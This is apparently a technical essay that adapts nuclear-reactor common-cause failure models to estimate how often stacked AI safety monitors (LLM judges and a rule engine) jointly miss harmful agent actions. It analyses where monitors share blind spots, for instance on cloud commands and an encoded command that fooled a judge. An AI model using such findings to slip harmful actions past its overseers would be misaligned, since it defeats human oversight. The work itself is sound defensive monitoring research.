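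*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension of the model that calculates separate alpha factors for five groups of causes, such as design, environment and human error. The overall alpha factor is the average of these, weighted by how many events each group of causes produced. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, α₂ in a group of two is 0.011 over all causes but 0.035 for environmental ones. The industry had complained that after a failure with a known cause, the ordinary model still included unrelated causes.

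An AI operator could use the same division after discovering that an encoded command had fooled one judge. It would calculate alpha factors only from events involving encoded commands, and these factors might be much higher than the overall ones. But dividing the events leaves fewer in each group. Ma and colleagues also find that the cause categories in the reactor database often don't match the problem under investigation. For now, they prefer separate alpha factors for each type of component.

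### Why US reactor models mainly use alpha factors

In 1998, Marshall and colleagues recommended the alpha factor model over the MGL model because it is firmly based on statistical sampling and therefore gives defensible uncertainty distributions. Their report still included MGL parameters for every data set, so plants that used the older model could keep using it.

Institutional support has probably mattered as much. Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause events for the NRC, and O'Connor and Mosleh note that the NRC's software also supports the alpha factor model. The laboratory re-estimates the alpha factors every five years. The current values use data from 2006 to 2020, and Ma and colleagues expected work on the 2011–2025 data to begin in 2026. An analyst at a US plant can therefore look up an alpha factor and its uncertainty for a particular type of pump.

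Canada's nuclear regulator received different advice. In *Statistical Analysis of Common Cause Failure Data*, Pandey reviewed the available models for the regulator and judged the General Multiple Failure Rate model the most suitable. It uses separate rates for failures of one component, two together, three together, and so on, and analysts can calculate alpha factors from those rates.

AI operators have no equivalent of the NRC's database, so only the statistical reasons apply to them. An operator whose layers have all judged the same large test set may not need a ratio model, because *n*ₖ/*N* gives the joint miss rates directly, much as Pandey's preferred model does for pumps. Alpha factors are useful when the operator changes a judge, moves to a new kind of traffic or has only a small local test, and needs to combine a new miss rate with older evidence about how the layers share misses.

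## The three models compared when the truth is known

Yang's counts show what a set of judges did on 560 actions, but nobody knows the true probabilities behind them. In a study for the NRC, Kelly and Hemphill avoided this problem by choosing the probabilities themselves. They simulated failures in invented groups of three, five and nine components, then compared the estimates from several common-cause models with the true values.

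### How the simulated components failed

Most of the simulated records came from the *binomial failure rate* model, which Vesely introduced in 1977 and Atwood developed. In this model, shocks arrive at random, and during a shock each component fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. Components can also fail individually without a shock. In oversight, a shock would be a demand with some confusing feature, and *p* would be the chance that any one judge misses it.

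If shocks occur at rate μ, the rate at which *k* particular components out of *m* fail together (for *k* of two or more) is

μ · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)ᵐ⁻ᵏ.

Atwood found that this underestimated failures of the whole group, and added *lethal shocks*, which always defeat every component.

Kelly and Hemphill varied *p* from 0.1 to 0.9, ran the model with and without lethal shocks, and simulated 1,000 records for each combination of settings. Many records were nearly empty, as many are at real plants. In one combination with three components, 762 of the 1,000 records had no joint failures apart from lethal shocks.

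Records with no common-cause failures were left out, because analysts at the time did not normally include plants without any. Leaving them out raises the estimates whichever model is used. The remaining 238 records averaged 1.1 two-component failures each, while the chosen rates imply an average of 0.27 over all 1,000. An AI operator would make the same mistake by estimating the rate of joint misses only from test sets that contained some.

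In a second simulation, Kelly and Hemphill added extra failures of two, three and all five components, which the binomial model does not predict. A third simulation pooled records from three plants with different failure rates.

They compared the beta factor, the MGL model, the basic parameter model and several versions of the binomial failure rate model. They also considered the C-factor, the ratio of common-cause events to independent failures, which comes from a Swedish reactor study. They dropped it because the only definition they found useful counts every joint failure as a failure of the whole group, which makes its estimates at least as high as the beta factor's.

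The tests did not include the alpha factor model, but its point estimates match those of the MGL model, so the MGL results apply to it too, except where the analyst adds a prior. Both models also match the basic parameter model when all the groups are the same size.

### The size of the group is not the whole explanation

Kelly and Hemphill concluded that the beta factor is adequate for three components but far too high for larger groups. NUREG/CR-5485 rates it a little more favorably, as slightly conservative for up to three or four trains (complete redundant lines of equipment) and more conservative beyond that.

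We can calculate the error directly from the rates that Kelly and Hemphill chose. The table shows the beta factor's estimate divided by the true value, assuming a record long enough to remove random error. A weak shock has a 10% chance of defeating each component.

| Simulated group | All components fail | Most components fail |
|---|---|---|
| Three, weak shocks | 19 | 0.7 |
| Five, weak shocks | 3,400 | 4 |
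| Nine, weak shocks | 57 million | 64 |
| Five, weak shocks and some lethal ones | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Five, extra failures of two, three and five | 42 | 20 |

The errors were often larger when the study's records were sparse. For three components with weak shocks, the estimates were 19 to 80 times too high. Kelly and Hemphill treat this case as an exception to their conclusion.

The beta factor's error grows with group size only if the shared causes usually leave some components working. Adding lethal shocks at a tenth of the rate of the weak ones reduces the error for five components from a factor of 3,400 to 1.3. An operator therefore can't tell from the number of layers alone whether the beta factor is safe to use.

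The last row shows where the error comes from. In 24 hours, each pair of these five components had a 0.24% chance of failing together while the others worked, and all five had a 0.024% chance of failing together. Each component belongs to four pairs, so pair failures make up 0.96 percentage points of its failure probability. The beta factor counts nearly all of this as failure of the whole group, so it gives a probability of about 1.0% that all five fail together.

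Kelly and Hemphill report an even larger error, of 47,000 times the truth, for failures of four components out of five. But they applied the beta factor's single shared rate to every group of two, three and four components as well as to all five, while the usual version applies it only to all five. This also explains why they could call the beta factor "always conservative", even though the usual version's estimate is too low for three components under the majority rule.

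With five layers, the majority error can go either way. A majority system fails when at least three layers miss, so the model makes two opposite mistakes:

- It turns some two-layer misses, which the system survives, into failures.
- It turns three-layer and four-layer misses into a smaller number of five-layer misses, and so loses some real failures.

If we ignore chance coincidences, the majority estimate is too high when 2*n*₂ is greater than 2*n*₃ + *n*₄, and too low when 2*n*₂ is smaller. With three layers, the estimate is too low unless fault-tree software adds enough chance coincidences to raise it above the true value.

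### Rare failures and pooled records

The MGL and basic parameter estimates had the smallest errors wherever the records contained failures of the relevant size. In the second simulation, they were nearly unbiased for failures of two, three and all five components. They were poor for failures too rare to appear in the records. With weak shocks and no lethal ones, all five components fail together about twice in 100 million days. Most records contained no such failure and so gave an estimate of zero.

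Adding a prior avoids an estimate of zero, but the resulting estimate can be far too high. With a standard uninformative prior, the MGL estimates for this event were 70 to about 420 times too high. The binomial failure rate model did better because the probability of a five-component failure can be calculated from the number and size of smaller failures. Estimates from its best versions were about 2 to 21 times too high.

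Those versions needed information that AI logs don't contain. The analyst had to recognise when a shared cause had defeated only one component, and separate lethal shocks from ordinary ones. If the analyst can't identify the single-component cases, the model can't produce a useful estimate when every joint failure in the record involves exactly two components.

The extrapolation also depends on the binomial assumption. In the second simulation, the basic version of the model underestimated the probability of all five components failing by about 80%, because it did not allow for lethal shocks. The results for Yang's judges suggest a milder form of the same problem. Kelly and Hemphill prove that the model matches the counts exactly for three components, provided that the data include failures of one, of two and of all three. With four judges, it cannot match every count exactly. When fitted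 to the number and average size of the joint misses, it predicts about 12 demands missed by all four judges, but there were 19.

When the third simulation pooled three plants with different kinds of shock, no model gave good estimates for the plant with the fewest joint failures. The MGL estimate for all five components failing at that plant was about 240 times too high, because the pooled estimate was close to the average of the three plants and another plant had almost 700 times as many of these failures. That average is necessarily too low for the plant with the most failures of this kind.

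Kelly and Hemphill recommend the basic parameter model for accurate work and the beta factor only for preliminary screening. For a system that fails whenever at least *K* components fail, they suggest adding up all the events in which *K* or more fail. This suits majority systems, because a small test is more likely to contain a miss by three or more layers than a miss by all five.

### Ten teams and one feedwater system

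A simulation gives clean counts, but analysts of real systems first have to decide what their records mean. In 1984 and 1985, the European Community's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, organised an exercise that showed how much this matters. Ten teams from eight countries analysed common-cause failures in the same system, the emergency feedwater supply of the Grohnde reactor in West Germany. According to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987), the organisers wanted to measure the uncertainty in such analyses and eventually agree on a standard procedure.

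All teams in the exercise used the same system boundaries, definition of success and treatment of independent failures, but each chose its own common-cause methods and data. For one part, they all interpreted the same set of US failure reports.

Mosleh and Fleming write that most of the variation analysts introduced came from the qualitative stage, when they decided which dependencies to include and how. The largest uncertainties were in collecting and interpreting data. Once the teams had agreed on the system logic and read the data consistently, the choice among established models made little difference. This summary ranks the causes of disagreement but does not quantify them, so it does not show how large the remaining differences between models were.

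Several established models give identical estimates from the same counts, but the beta factor is not one of them. Its large errors in the simulations are a reason not to extend the Ispra conclusion to every choice of model.

For Yang's four judges, using the beta factor model instead of the MGL model roughly triples the estimated joint miss rate. Counting requests for human review as misses nearly quadruples the observed joint miss rate.

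Another report from the Ispra exercise, *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), warns about applying data from one system to another with a different degree of redundancy, where two kinds of error can produce "extremely pessimistic" results. Applying a β from four judges to a pair could do the same.

Two decades later, German and Nordic utilities compared German, Finnish and Swedish methods on diesel generators and centrifugal pumps, mainly in groups of four. The German utilities had sponsored a data project whose figures for failures of many components at once seemed too high to them. In *Dependency Analysis Guidance*, Becker, Jänkälä and colleagues (2007) again found that the interpretation of the data significantly affected the results.

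They suggested agreeing on a formula for scoring each event, based on how badly each component was impaired, how far apart the failures were in time, and how likely the failures were to have shared a cause. An AI operator could similarly write down, before looking at the results, how to count warnings, requests for review, timeouts and doubtful labels.

### Five layers with the same pairwise overlap

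Even perfectly consistent counts can fail to determine the answer if they cover only pairs. In *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, Lagos and Ávila (2026) compared several failure models for a study of when to repair networks. To make the comparison fair, they gave each model the same *pairwise beta factor*, the fraction of one component's failures that come from events that also cause a particular other component to fail.

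The models gave the same results for every pair of components but different results for larger groups. With 30 components and a pairwise beta factor of 20%, the first failure event defeated an average of 1.2 components in one model and 6.0 in another.

Their formulas also work for a small oversight system. Suppose five similar layers face 1,000 demands. Each layer misses 112, and any two layers share 56 misses, so the pairwise beta factor is 0.5. Three of the models from the study fit this description:

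- **All or nothing.** This is the beta factor model.
- **Equal shocks.** This is the binomial failure rate model with *p* = 0.5. Shocks arrive on 224 demands. Each particular combination of layers misses 224 × (1/2)⁵ = 7 of them, so the ten possible pairs account for 70.
- **Varying shocks.** Some shocks are more severe than others, and mild ones are more common.

Each of the first five rows gives the number of demands missed by exactly the number of layers in its label. For simplicity, the table leaves out chance coincidences between separate causes.

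| | All or nothing | Varying shocks | Equal shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer misses | 280 | 80 | 35 |
| Two miss | 0 | 64 | 70 |
| Three miss | 0 | 48 | 70 |
| Four miss | 0 | 32 | 35 |
| All five miss | 56 | 16 | 7 |
| **Any-layer failures** | **56** | **16** | **7** |
| **Majority failures** | **56** | **96** | **112** |
| Beta factor's estimate for either rule | 56 | 96 | 105 |

The all-or-nothing pattern is the worst of the three for an any-layer system and the best for a majority system. An operator who had tested the layers only in pairs could not tell which pattern applied. Using the pairwise value of 0.5 as β would give an estimate of 56 failures in every case. With equal shocks, that is eight times the correct figure for an any-layer system and half the correct figure for a majority system.

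The last row uses the ordinary β, based on misses shared with at least one other layer. It is much too high for an any-layer system under both shock patterns. For a majority system, it is slightly too low with equal shocks and exactly right with varying shocks, because there the two mistakes cancel out. The MGL and alpha factor models, fitted to the full counts, would reproduce every column.

The middle column is probably the closest match for Yang's judges, because it rests on nearly the same assumption as the varying-difficulty model that predicted their joint misses well from pairwise figures.

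### Which way each model errs

In the table, "too high" means the model predicts more system failures than occur. The first two columns of results assume that the operator estimated the model from tests of the same layers on similar demands.

| Model | Any-layer rule | Majority rule | What can reverse the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta factor | Too high if some shared misses spare at least one layer | Three layers: too low. Five layers: too high if 2*n*₂ exceeds 2*n*₃ + *n*₄ | Any-layer: a β borrowed from components that share fewer failures. Majority, three layers: many chance coincidences. Majority, five layers: more misses by three or four layers |
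| MGL | About right, but zero if no demand in a small test defeated every layer | About right, and less likely to be zero | A prior that is too strong for a small test, or data pooled with systems that have more joint misses, can make a low estimate too high |
| Alpha factor | Same as MGL | Same as MGL | Same as MGL. The wrong testing formula can also push the estimate either way |
| Binomial failure rate, without lethal shocks | Four or more layers: too low if some demands defeat every layer | Five layers: often too high in the same situation | Any-layer: shared misses that rarely spread beyond two or three layers. Majority: many misses by exactly three layers |

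## How much data each model needs, and what can be borrowed

The beta factor model needs the per-layer miss rate *Q*ₜ and one shared fraction, however many layers there are. For *m* layers, the MGL model needs *Q*ₜ and *m* − 1 fractions. The alpha factor model needs the same number of inputs, because its *m* fractions add up to one and the last can be calculated from the others. With five layers, the beta factor model needs two numbers and each of the other models needs five.

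The models also need different numbers of verdicts. To estimate β, an operator can send each harmful test action to one randomly chosen judge and call the others, one at a time, only after a miss, stopping as soon as a second judge misses too. With the three Claude judges, at least one other judge would share about 75% of the first judge's misses, so β would be about 0.75. But the operator would not learn whether the third judge also missed, and so could not estimate γ or α₃. The MGL and alpha factor models need every layer's verdict on the same labelled demands.

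### Why layers should keep judging after a catch

Suppose Haiku judges every action first and Opus sees only what Haiku lets through. On Yang's 560 harmful actions, with requests for review counted as misses, Haiku misses 76, and Opus then misses 35 of those. The log records all 35 joint misses, but it leaves out another 26 actions that Haiku caught and Opus would have missed.

If the operator later drops Haiku to save money, the log would lead them to expect Opus alone to miss 35 actions, when the real number is 61. The sharing fraction β is also too high when calculated from this log, at 70/111, or 0.63, compared with 70/137, or 0.51, from the full set of verdicts.

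An operator can avoid this without running every layer on all live traffic. It could send a random 1% of blocked actions to the remaining layers, record their verdicts without acting on them, and count each of these actions as 100. Someone still has to check which actions were harmful. On a labelled test set, getting every layer's verdict on every action takes little compute. Yang's three Claude judges read all 1,119 actions in 336 calls, at about ten actions per call.

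### How many harmful demands?

An operator who has every layer's verdicts on a large, representative test set can count joint misses directly. The precision of the estimated joint-miss rate depends mainly on how many joint misses the test set contains. Ten are enough for a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about half the estimated rate to nearly twice it.

| Joint miss rate | Example | Demands needed to expect ten joint misses | Demands without a joint miss needed to rule out this rate |
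|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | three Claude judges | 175 | 51 |
| 3.4% | four judges | 295 | 87 |
| 0.36% | rule engine and four judges | 2,800 | 838 |
| 0.01% | a target of 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | about 30,000 |

The last column uses a one-sided 95% limit. If *N* demands produce no joint miss, the highest rate consistent with the result is 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*), or roughly 3/*N*.

All these demands have to be harmful. If one live action in 1,000 is harmful, an operator would have to label 100 million live actions to find 100,000 harmful ones. In practice, operators have to write or generate test cases, which may not resemble real harmful actions.

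A small test with no joint misses can be less reassuring than it looks. On the 129 harmful actions in Yang's internal collection, the rule engine never missed the same action as any of the judges. This result is still consistent with a joint miss rate of up to 2.3%. It is also weak evidence of independence, because the rule engine missed about 6% of these actions. If a judge independently missed 10%, we would expect only 0.8 joint misses.

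Showing that two layers are close to independent takes more data than showing that they overlap. Yang tried to show near-independence between the rule engine and each judge using the odds ratio, which is the odds that the judge misses an action the rule engine missed, divided by the odds that it misses an action the rule engine caught. If the two are independent, the ratio is 1. Before running the test, Yang decided to count a ratio between 0.5 and 2 as close enough. With 560 demands, three of the four pairs could not have passed even if their measured ratio had been exactly 1. For the rule engine and GPT-5.5, the 90% interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02.

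### What a ratio model can save

The MGL and alpha factor models are useful for combining data from different sources. When all the data come from one test, they do not overcome this shortage, because they just return the observed joint miss rate.

Suppose an operator runs the three Claude judges on 200 harmful actions from its own traffic, and they miss 9% on average. In Yang's data, 96 of the 244 misses (39%) were on actions that all three judges missed. Multiplying the two percentages gives a joint miss rate of 3.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 5%. If the operator instead counted joint misses directly and found seven, the estimate would also be 3.5%, but the interval would be 1.4% to 7.1%.

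The narrower interval is justified only if the 39% also holds for the operator's traffic. Otherwise, borrowing that figure makes the estimate less accurate even though the interval is narrower.

### How reactor analysts stretch a few events

Reactor analysts split ambiguous events between categories, as in the earlier example of the five diesel generators. They record the split as an *impact vector*, which lists how much of the event to count as one component failing, as two failing, and so on.

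One event in the US database, from a group of two components, has the vector (1.8, 0.1). This fits a case where both components failed but there was only a 10% chance that the failures were connected. The event therefore counts as 0.1 of a joint failure, and the 90% chance that the failures were separate adds 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 single failures. Analysts add up these vectors across events to get the counts *n*ₖ, so the counts need not be whole numbers.

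The method could help with AI judges whose verdicts change from run to run. Suppose an operator shows the same harmful action to two judges ten times each. One misses it three times and the other six times. If the two judges' run-to-run variation is independent, the action counts as 0.18 of a joint miss (0.3 × 0.6), 0.54 of a miss by exactly one judge, and 0.28 of a catch by both. If each judge ran only once, the operator could record only one joint miss or none.

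Analysts pool events from many plants. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, a 2021 Idaho National Laboratory report, used 268 common-cause events and about 7,500 independent failures from 1997 to 2015. It adjusted these counts to represent groups of every size from 2 to 16 components. For groups of three, this gave 21 events in which all three components failed, out of 4,492 failure events, so α₃ is 0.0047.

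The report turned these fractions into generic priors, which analysts combine with data on a particular type of component. The prior for groups of three has Dirichlet parameters of 57.98, 0.85 and 0.28. These sum to about 59, so the prior has the weight of about 59 failure events, although it was built from thousands. The report gave it this low weight so that data on the specific component could outweigh it.

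Priors have to be updated, and the changes can be large. The mean α₃ for groups of three was 0.0258 with data from 1980 to 1995, more than five times the 2021 value. Between the two estimates, joint failures became rarer and the methods changed. According to the same report, several published updates printed a set of priors from 2007 while the software was still using the 2005 set, which had a mean α₂ for pairs of 0.041 instead of 0.026.

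Common-cause events are also becoming rarer, which leaves less data for new estimates. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that US plants recorded 32.8 common-cause events a year in 1997–2001 but only 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. Events that disabled a whole group fell from five a year to one every two years. The laboratory uses a rolling 15-year window, and Ma and colleagues say it may need a new method once the older events drop out. AI operators can generate more test data whenever they like, but a 15-year window wouldn't work for them because a judge's model can change in the middle of a test.

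### Adjusting counts for the number of layers

Pooling data from different systems requires a way to convert counts between groups of different sizes. Going from a larger group to a smaller one uses the averaging described earlier for dropping a judge at random. With one of four layers gone, the expected counts for the remaining three are:

- all three miss: *n*₄ + *n*₃/4
- exactly two miss: 3*n*₃/4 + *n*₂/2
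- exactly one misses: *n*₂/2 + 3*n*₁/4

For Yang's four judges, this gives 24.5, 41.5 and 67.75, while the three Claude judges had 32, 44 and 60.

Going from a smaller group to a larger one requires a guess about components that nobody tested. The reactor method uses a *mapping-up factor*, ρ, the chance that a shared cause also defeats the added component. To go from three to four, the formulas are:

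- all four miss: ρ*n*₃
- exactly three miss: ρ*n*₂ + (1 − ρ)*n*₃
- exactly two miss: ρ*n*₁ + (1 − ρ)*n*₂
- exactly one misses: (4/3)(1 − ρ)*n*₁

The counts on the right are those for the original group of three. An established formula also estimates ρ from them. For three components, it is

ρ = (2*n*₂ + 6*n*₃) / (2 × (*n*₁ + 2*n*₂ + 3*n*₃)).

For the three Claude judges, this is 280/488, or 0.574, the same as their average pairwise β. Yang's data provide a test because GPT-5.5 judged all the same actions.

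| Judges that missed the demand | Predicted from the three Claude judges | Observed with GPT-5.5 added |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 34 | 57 |
| Exactly two | 53 | 50 |
| Exactly three | 39 | 22 |
| All four | 18 | 19 |

The prediction for an any-layer system is good, even though it uses no information about GPT-5.5. But for a system that fails when at least three of four judges miss, the prediction is 57 failures instead of 41.

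This is because the method uses the same ρ however many of the original judges missed a demand. GPT-5.5 missed 19 of the 32 demands that all three Claude judges missed (59%), but only 9 of the 44 that exactly two missed (20%) and 15 of the 60 that exactly one missed (25%). A value of 0.574 happens to be about right for the first group but is much too high for the other two. Using 59% for all three groups would still be too high for those two, and an operator considering a fourth judge would not know that figure.

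Reactor analysts have had trouble with mapping up too. According to *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, they used to cap ρ at 0.85 but now cap it at 0.5, because the higher cap proved too conservative. Even with ρ at 0.5, converting the events that disabled a whole group would have added 27 artificial three-component failures to the 12 real ones, 17 from mapping pairs up and 10 from mapping larger groups down. This is probably why the standard procedure fits a curve to these events instead. The report also identifies errors in several published formulas for mapping up by two or more components.

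O'Connor and Mosleh also point out that a single failure may be independent, or may come from a cause that could have spread but didn't. Mapping up treats these cases differently. We can infer a lot about a fourth pump from one that fails alone in a flood, but nothing from one that fails alone because of a worn part. An AI verdict log doesn't distinguish between the two cases. For one extra judge, running that judge on the existing test set is better than mapping up.

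### Can reactor values stand in for missing AI data?

An operator with no joint test results might be tempted to start from the reactor priors. The table compares the average values of those priors with the fractions from Yang's judges.

| | Reactor components | Yang's judges |
|---|---|---|
| **Group of three** | | |
| α₁ | 0.981 | 0.441 |
| α₂ | 0.014 | 0.324 |
| α₃ | 0.0047 | 0.235 |
| **Group of four** | | |
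| α₁ | 0.980 | 0.385 |
| α₂ | 0.014 | 0.338 |
| α₃ | 0.0043 | 0.149 |
| α₄ | 0.0025 | 0.128 |

For groups of three, α₃ is 50 times higher for the Claude judges. The differences between types of reactor equipment are much smaller. Ma and colleagues report that average priors for pumps and generators are 40–70% below the generic ones, while those for strainers, which filter debris out of cooling water, are two to three times higher. Even these differences are large enough that they prefer separate priors.

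Applying the reactor fractions to the Claude judges' miss rate of 14.5% gives a prediction that a shared cause will make all three judges miss on 0.2% of demands. This is lower than the 0.28% expected from independent judges because reactor analysts assume that almost all failures involve one component, and they count chance coincidences separately in the fault tree. Adding those coincidences raises the prediction to about 0.55%, a tenth of the observed 5.7%.

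Combining the reactor prior with a small AI test does not fix this. Suppose the test produces 13 failure events: one judge misses in six of them, two miss in four, and all three miss in three. On their own, these counts give a joint miss rate of 5.7%. Adding the reactor prior, which has a weight of 59 events, lowers the estimate to 1.7%. Even with all 136 of Yang's events, the prior lowers the estimate to 4.6%.

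So an operator would do better with a weak prior that treats all the fractions alike than with reactor values, which are not a cautious default for AI judges. Reactor data may eventually include a closer comparison. Ma and colleagues write that the NRC has asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether plant experience can supply common-cause estimates for digital control systems, including redundant copies of software. But that study was not finished, and a digital controller following fixed rules is still very different from a language model reading a shell command.

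### Do AI sharing fractions survive a change of version?

An alternative is to borrow fractions from other tests of AI judges. Yang's repeat run, which used older versions of some judges, partly tests this approach. Its correlations were close to those of the main run. The published range of the repeat run's correlations limits how many misses each pair could have shared, so the last two rows of the table give ranges.

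| | Main run | Repeat run |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku's misses | 76 | 65 |
| Opus's misses | 61 | 72 |
| Sonnet's misses | 107 | 31 |
| Average miss rate | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| Demands that a pair misses together, on average | 8.3% | 4.0–5.9% |
| Average pairwise β | 0.57 | 0.40–0.59 |

An operator who measured the new miss rate of 10.0% and borrowed the old β of 0.57 would predict that a pair of judges misses 5.7% of demands together. The true figure is between 4.0% and 5.9%, so the prediction is at most about 40% too high. Multiplying the judges' miss rates gives 0.9%, which is less than a quarter of the true figure. Borrowing β worked fairly well for pairs here, but the table does not show how often all three judges missed together in the repeat run.

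The fraction may have fallen because the judges became less alike. In the repeat run, Sonnet missed 31 demands and Opus missed 72. Even if Opus had also missed all 31 of Sonnet's, the pair's β would have been 62/103, or 0.60, compared with 0.63 in the main run. A borrowed fraction may therefore be unreliable after one judge has improved much more than the others.

The miss rate is much less safe to borrow, even for the same model. Opus 4.8 missed 72 harmful actions in the repeat run but 48 in an older archive, with requests for review counted as catches. The recorded version was the same, but the instructions and batch sizes differed. The changes affected false alarms even more. Sonnet 4.6 objected to 76 of 379 harmless actions in the repeat run and 6 in the archive. An operator needs to measure *Q*ₜ with its own prompts and way of sending actions to the judge.

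### Do they survive a change of traffic?

The evidence here is less encouraging. Yang found that the correlation between Haiku's and Sonnet's misses was 0.67 on the internal collection, 0.48 on the independent one and 0.26 on the external one, counting requests for review as catches. Some of this variation could be chance, because the external collection has only 87 harmful actions and this pair showed no clear difference between collections in a statistical test.

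RedCode-Exec, another team's benchmark of risky code, is a more severe test. Each of the three Claude judges missed between 60% and 73% of the 558 shell snippets that all three read. Independent judges that each miss about two-thirds of the snippets will share about two-thirds of their misses by chance, so a borrowed pairwise β of 0.57 is too low even for independent judges. With that β, we would expect a pair to miss about 38% of the snippets together, compared with 41–47% under independence. Yang's published figures imply that the real rate was between 56% and 62%.

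The rule engine's results changed the most. The table averages its joint misses with each of the four judges on Yang's own collections.

| Collection | Rule engine's miss rate | Rule engine and one judge both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | 6% | 0% |
| Independent | 6% | 1.8% |
| External | 53% | 5.7% |

The external collection has 16% of the harmful actions but 44% of the joint misses (20 of 45). The 2.0% average over all three collections would therefore badly mislead an operator whose agents mainly manage cloud infrastructure.

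Most of this increase comes from the rule engine missing more often, not from a stronger connection between its errors and the judges' errors. If the errors were independent, the four pairs would have about 16 joint misses in the external collection. They had 20, which is too few cases to distinguish independent errors from connected ones. The connection was clearer on RedCode-Exec, where the rule engine missed 77% of snippets, as the earlier comparison with complete overlap showed. An operator should not assume that rules and judges fail independently on commands the rules were not written for.

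An operator can use outside evidence without trusting it too much by giving it less weight. For example, it might multiply Yang's counts for the Claude judges by 0.1, which turns 60, 44 and 32 into 6, 4.4 and 3.2, and add them to its own counts. If a local test produced 12, 6 and 2 events, the totals would be 18, 10.4 and 5.2, and α₃ would be 0.15. The local counts alone give 0.10, and adding Yang's counts at full weight gives 0.22. The weight of 0.1 is a judgement, so the operator should try several weights and collect more local data if the decision depends on the weight.

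## Layers that are not alike

All three standard models treat the layers in a group as interchangeable, with equal miss rates and equal overlap in misses between every pair. This assumption fails badly when a group contains both language models and a rule engine. The table shows how many of Yang's 560 harmful actions each pair of layers missed together, counting requests for review as misses.

| | Rule engine | Haiku | Opus | Sonnet |
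|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Haiku** | 14 | | | |
| **Opus** | 7 | 35 | | |
| **Sonnet** | 14 | 52 | 53 | |
| **GPT-5.5** | 10 | 31 | 27 | 32 |

The average over the ten pairs is 27.5. An analyst who put all five layers in one group would use that figure for every pair. It is about half the true number for Opus and Sonnet, and four times the true number for Opus and the rule engine.

Larger combinations have the same problem. Yang's totals imply that exactly four of the five layers missed 21 actions, and that all five missed 2. The MGL and alpha factor models, fitted to these counts, give the correct number of joint misses for the full stack. But they also predict that if an operator removes any one layer, the other four will all miss 2 + 21/5 = 6.2 actions. Removing a judge actually leaves between 2 and 4 joint misses, while removing the rule engine leaves 19. An operator who relied on the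 models and removed the rule engine would let through about three times as many harmful actions as expected.

The beta factor model does much worse. It predicts 52 to 60 joint misses for the five layers (the published totals do not give an exact figure), but only 2 occurred.

### A separate group for the rule engine

The simplest remedy is to keep the four judges as one group and treat the rule engine as independent of it. If *q* is the rule engine's miss rate, then

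P(all five miss) = *Q*₄ × *q*.

The four judges missed 19 of the 560 actions together, and the rule engine missed 78. If the rule engine fails independently of the judges, all five should miss about 19 × 78/560 = 2.6 actions together, and they missed 2. This model needs four probabilities for the judges and one for the rule engine, no more than a single group of five would need.

The same division works for a majority rule. A five-layer system then fails when at least three layers miss:

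P(failure) = P(at least three judges miss) + P(exactly two judges miss) × *q*.

This gives 41 + 50 × 78/560, or about 48 actions, and Yang's totals imply that the true number is between 41 and 53. The rule engine cannot change the outcome for the first 41 because the judges outvote it.

Two joint misses are too few to confirm the model, because they are consistent with an expected number anywhere from 0.2 to 7.2. The true rate could be almost three times the prediction. The close match also depends on the scoring rule. If requests for review count as catches, the four judges together miss 5 actions and the rule engine misses 75, so the predicted number of joint misses falls to 0.7 while the observed number stays at 2.

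Pairing the rule engine with each judge gives more evidence. The four pairs had 45 shared misses, and about 42 would be expected if the misses were independent. But Yang's test did not establish independence for any of the pairs. Yang had also planned a looser criterion, a correlation below 0.30, which all four pairs met. However, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet met it too, although they clearly tend to miss the same actions, and Yang had decided in advance that such a result would disqualify the criterion.

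Combining the three collections probably makes the rule engine look more independent than it is. The rule engine did worst on the external collection, where no judge missed more than 4 of the 87 harmful actions, counting requests for review as catches. This difference can hide, in the combined figures, a tendency for the rule engine and the judges to miss the same actions within each collection. Yang's comparison within collections suggests this happened, since the odds ratios for the four pairs rose from 0.7–2.2 to 1.7–4.0, where 1 means independence. However, none of the within-collection ratios was statistically distinguishable from 1.

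An operator should therefore multiply within each type of traffic and then add the results. If an operator's agents mostly run cloud commands, *q* is about a half, so the rule engine would stop only about half of the actions that all the judges miss.

Independence can also fail when someone improves a layer. Yang tested an extra set of cloud rules that reduced the rule engine's misses from 78 to 62. The formula predicts that joint misses by all five layers will fall by a fifth, but the new rules caught no action that three or more of the judges had missed. In the external collection, all four judges had already caught every action that the new rules caught. This is only one set of rules, but it shows why an operator should remeasure the whole stack after improving a layer instead of multiplying by the new miss rate.

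The rule engine is still a useful layer, because it caught 28 of the 32 actions that all three Claude judges missed. GPT-5.5 caught only 13 of them, although it missed fewer actions overall than the rule engine. Even a crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of harmful actions, caught 2 of the 32.

### Does a judge from another vendor need its own group?

Yang's results suggest that judges from different vendors still tend to miss the same harmful actions. On the 431 harmful actions that the DeepSeek judge read, its misses had correlations of 0.40 to 0.50 with those of the other four judges, nearly as high as the correlations among the three Claude judges. The highest was with GPT-5.5, from a third vendor. The DeepSeek judge's correlation with the rule engine was only 0.06. An analyst who put each vendor in its own group and multiplied the groups' miss rates would greatly underestimate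 the rate of joint misses.

Vendor names are therefore a poor guide to which judges are alike, and comparing the models' writing may work slightly better. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. They measured how much more a file-compression program shrank two models' answers together than separately, after adjusting for length and character frequency. Pairs whose answers shared less structure were less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks.

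The relationship was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Groups of five models chosen for their variety gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under a majority vote than equally accurate groups. That could help an operator shortlist judges without labelled data. But the benchmarks were question-and-answer tests, so the operator would still need to run the shortlisted judges on the same harmful actions.

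### Reactor models for unlike components

Reactor analysts know about the symmetry problem. O'Connor and Mosleh note in *A general cause based methodology* (2016) that the popular common-cause models apply only to identical components.

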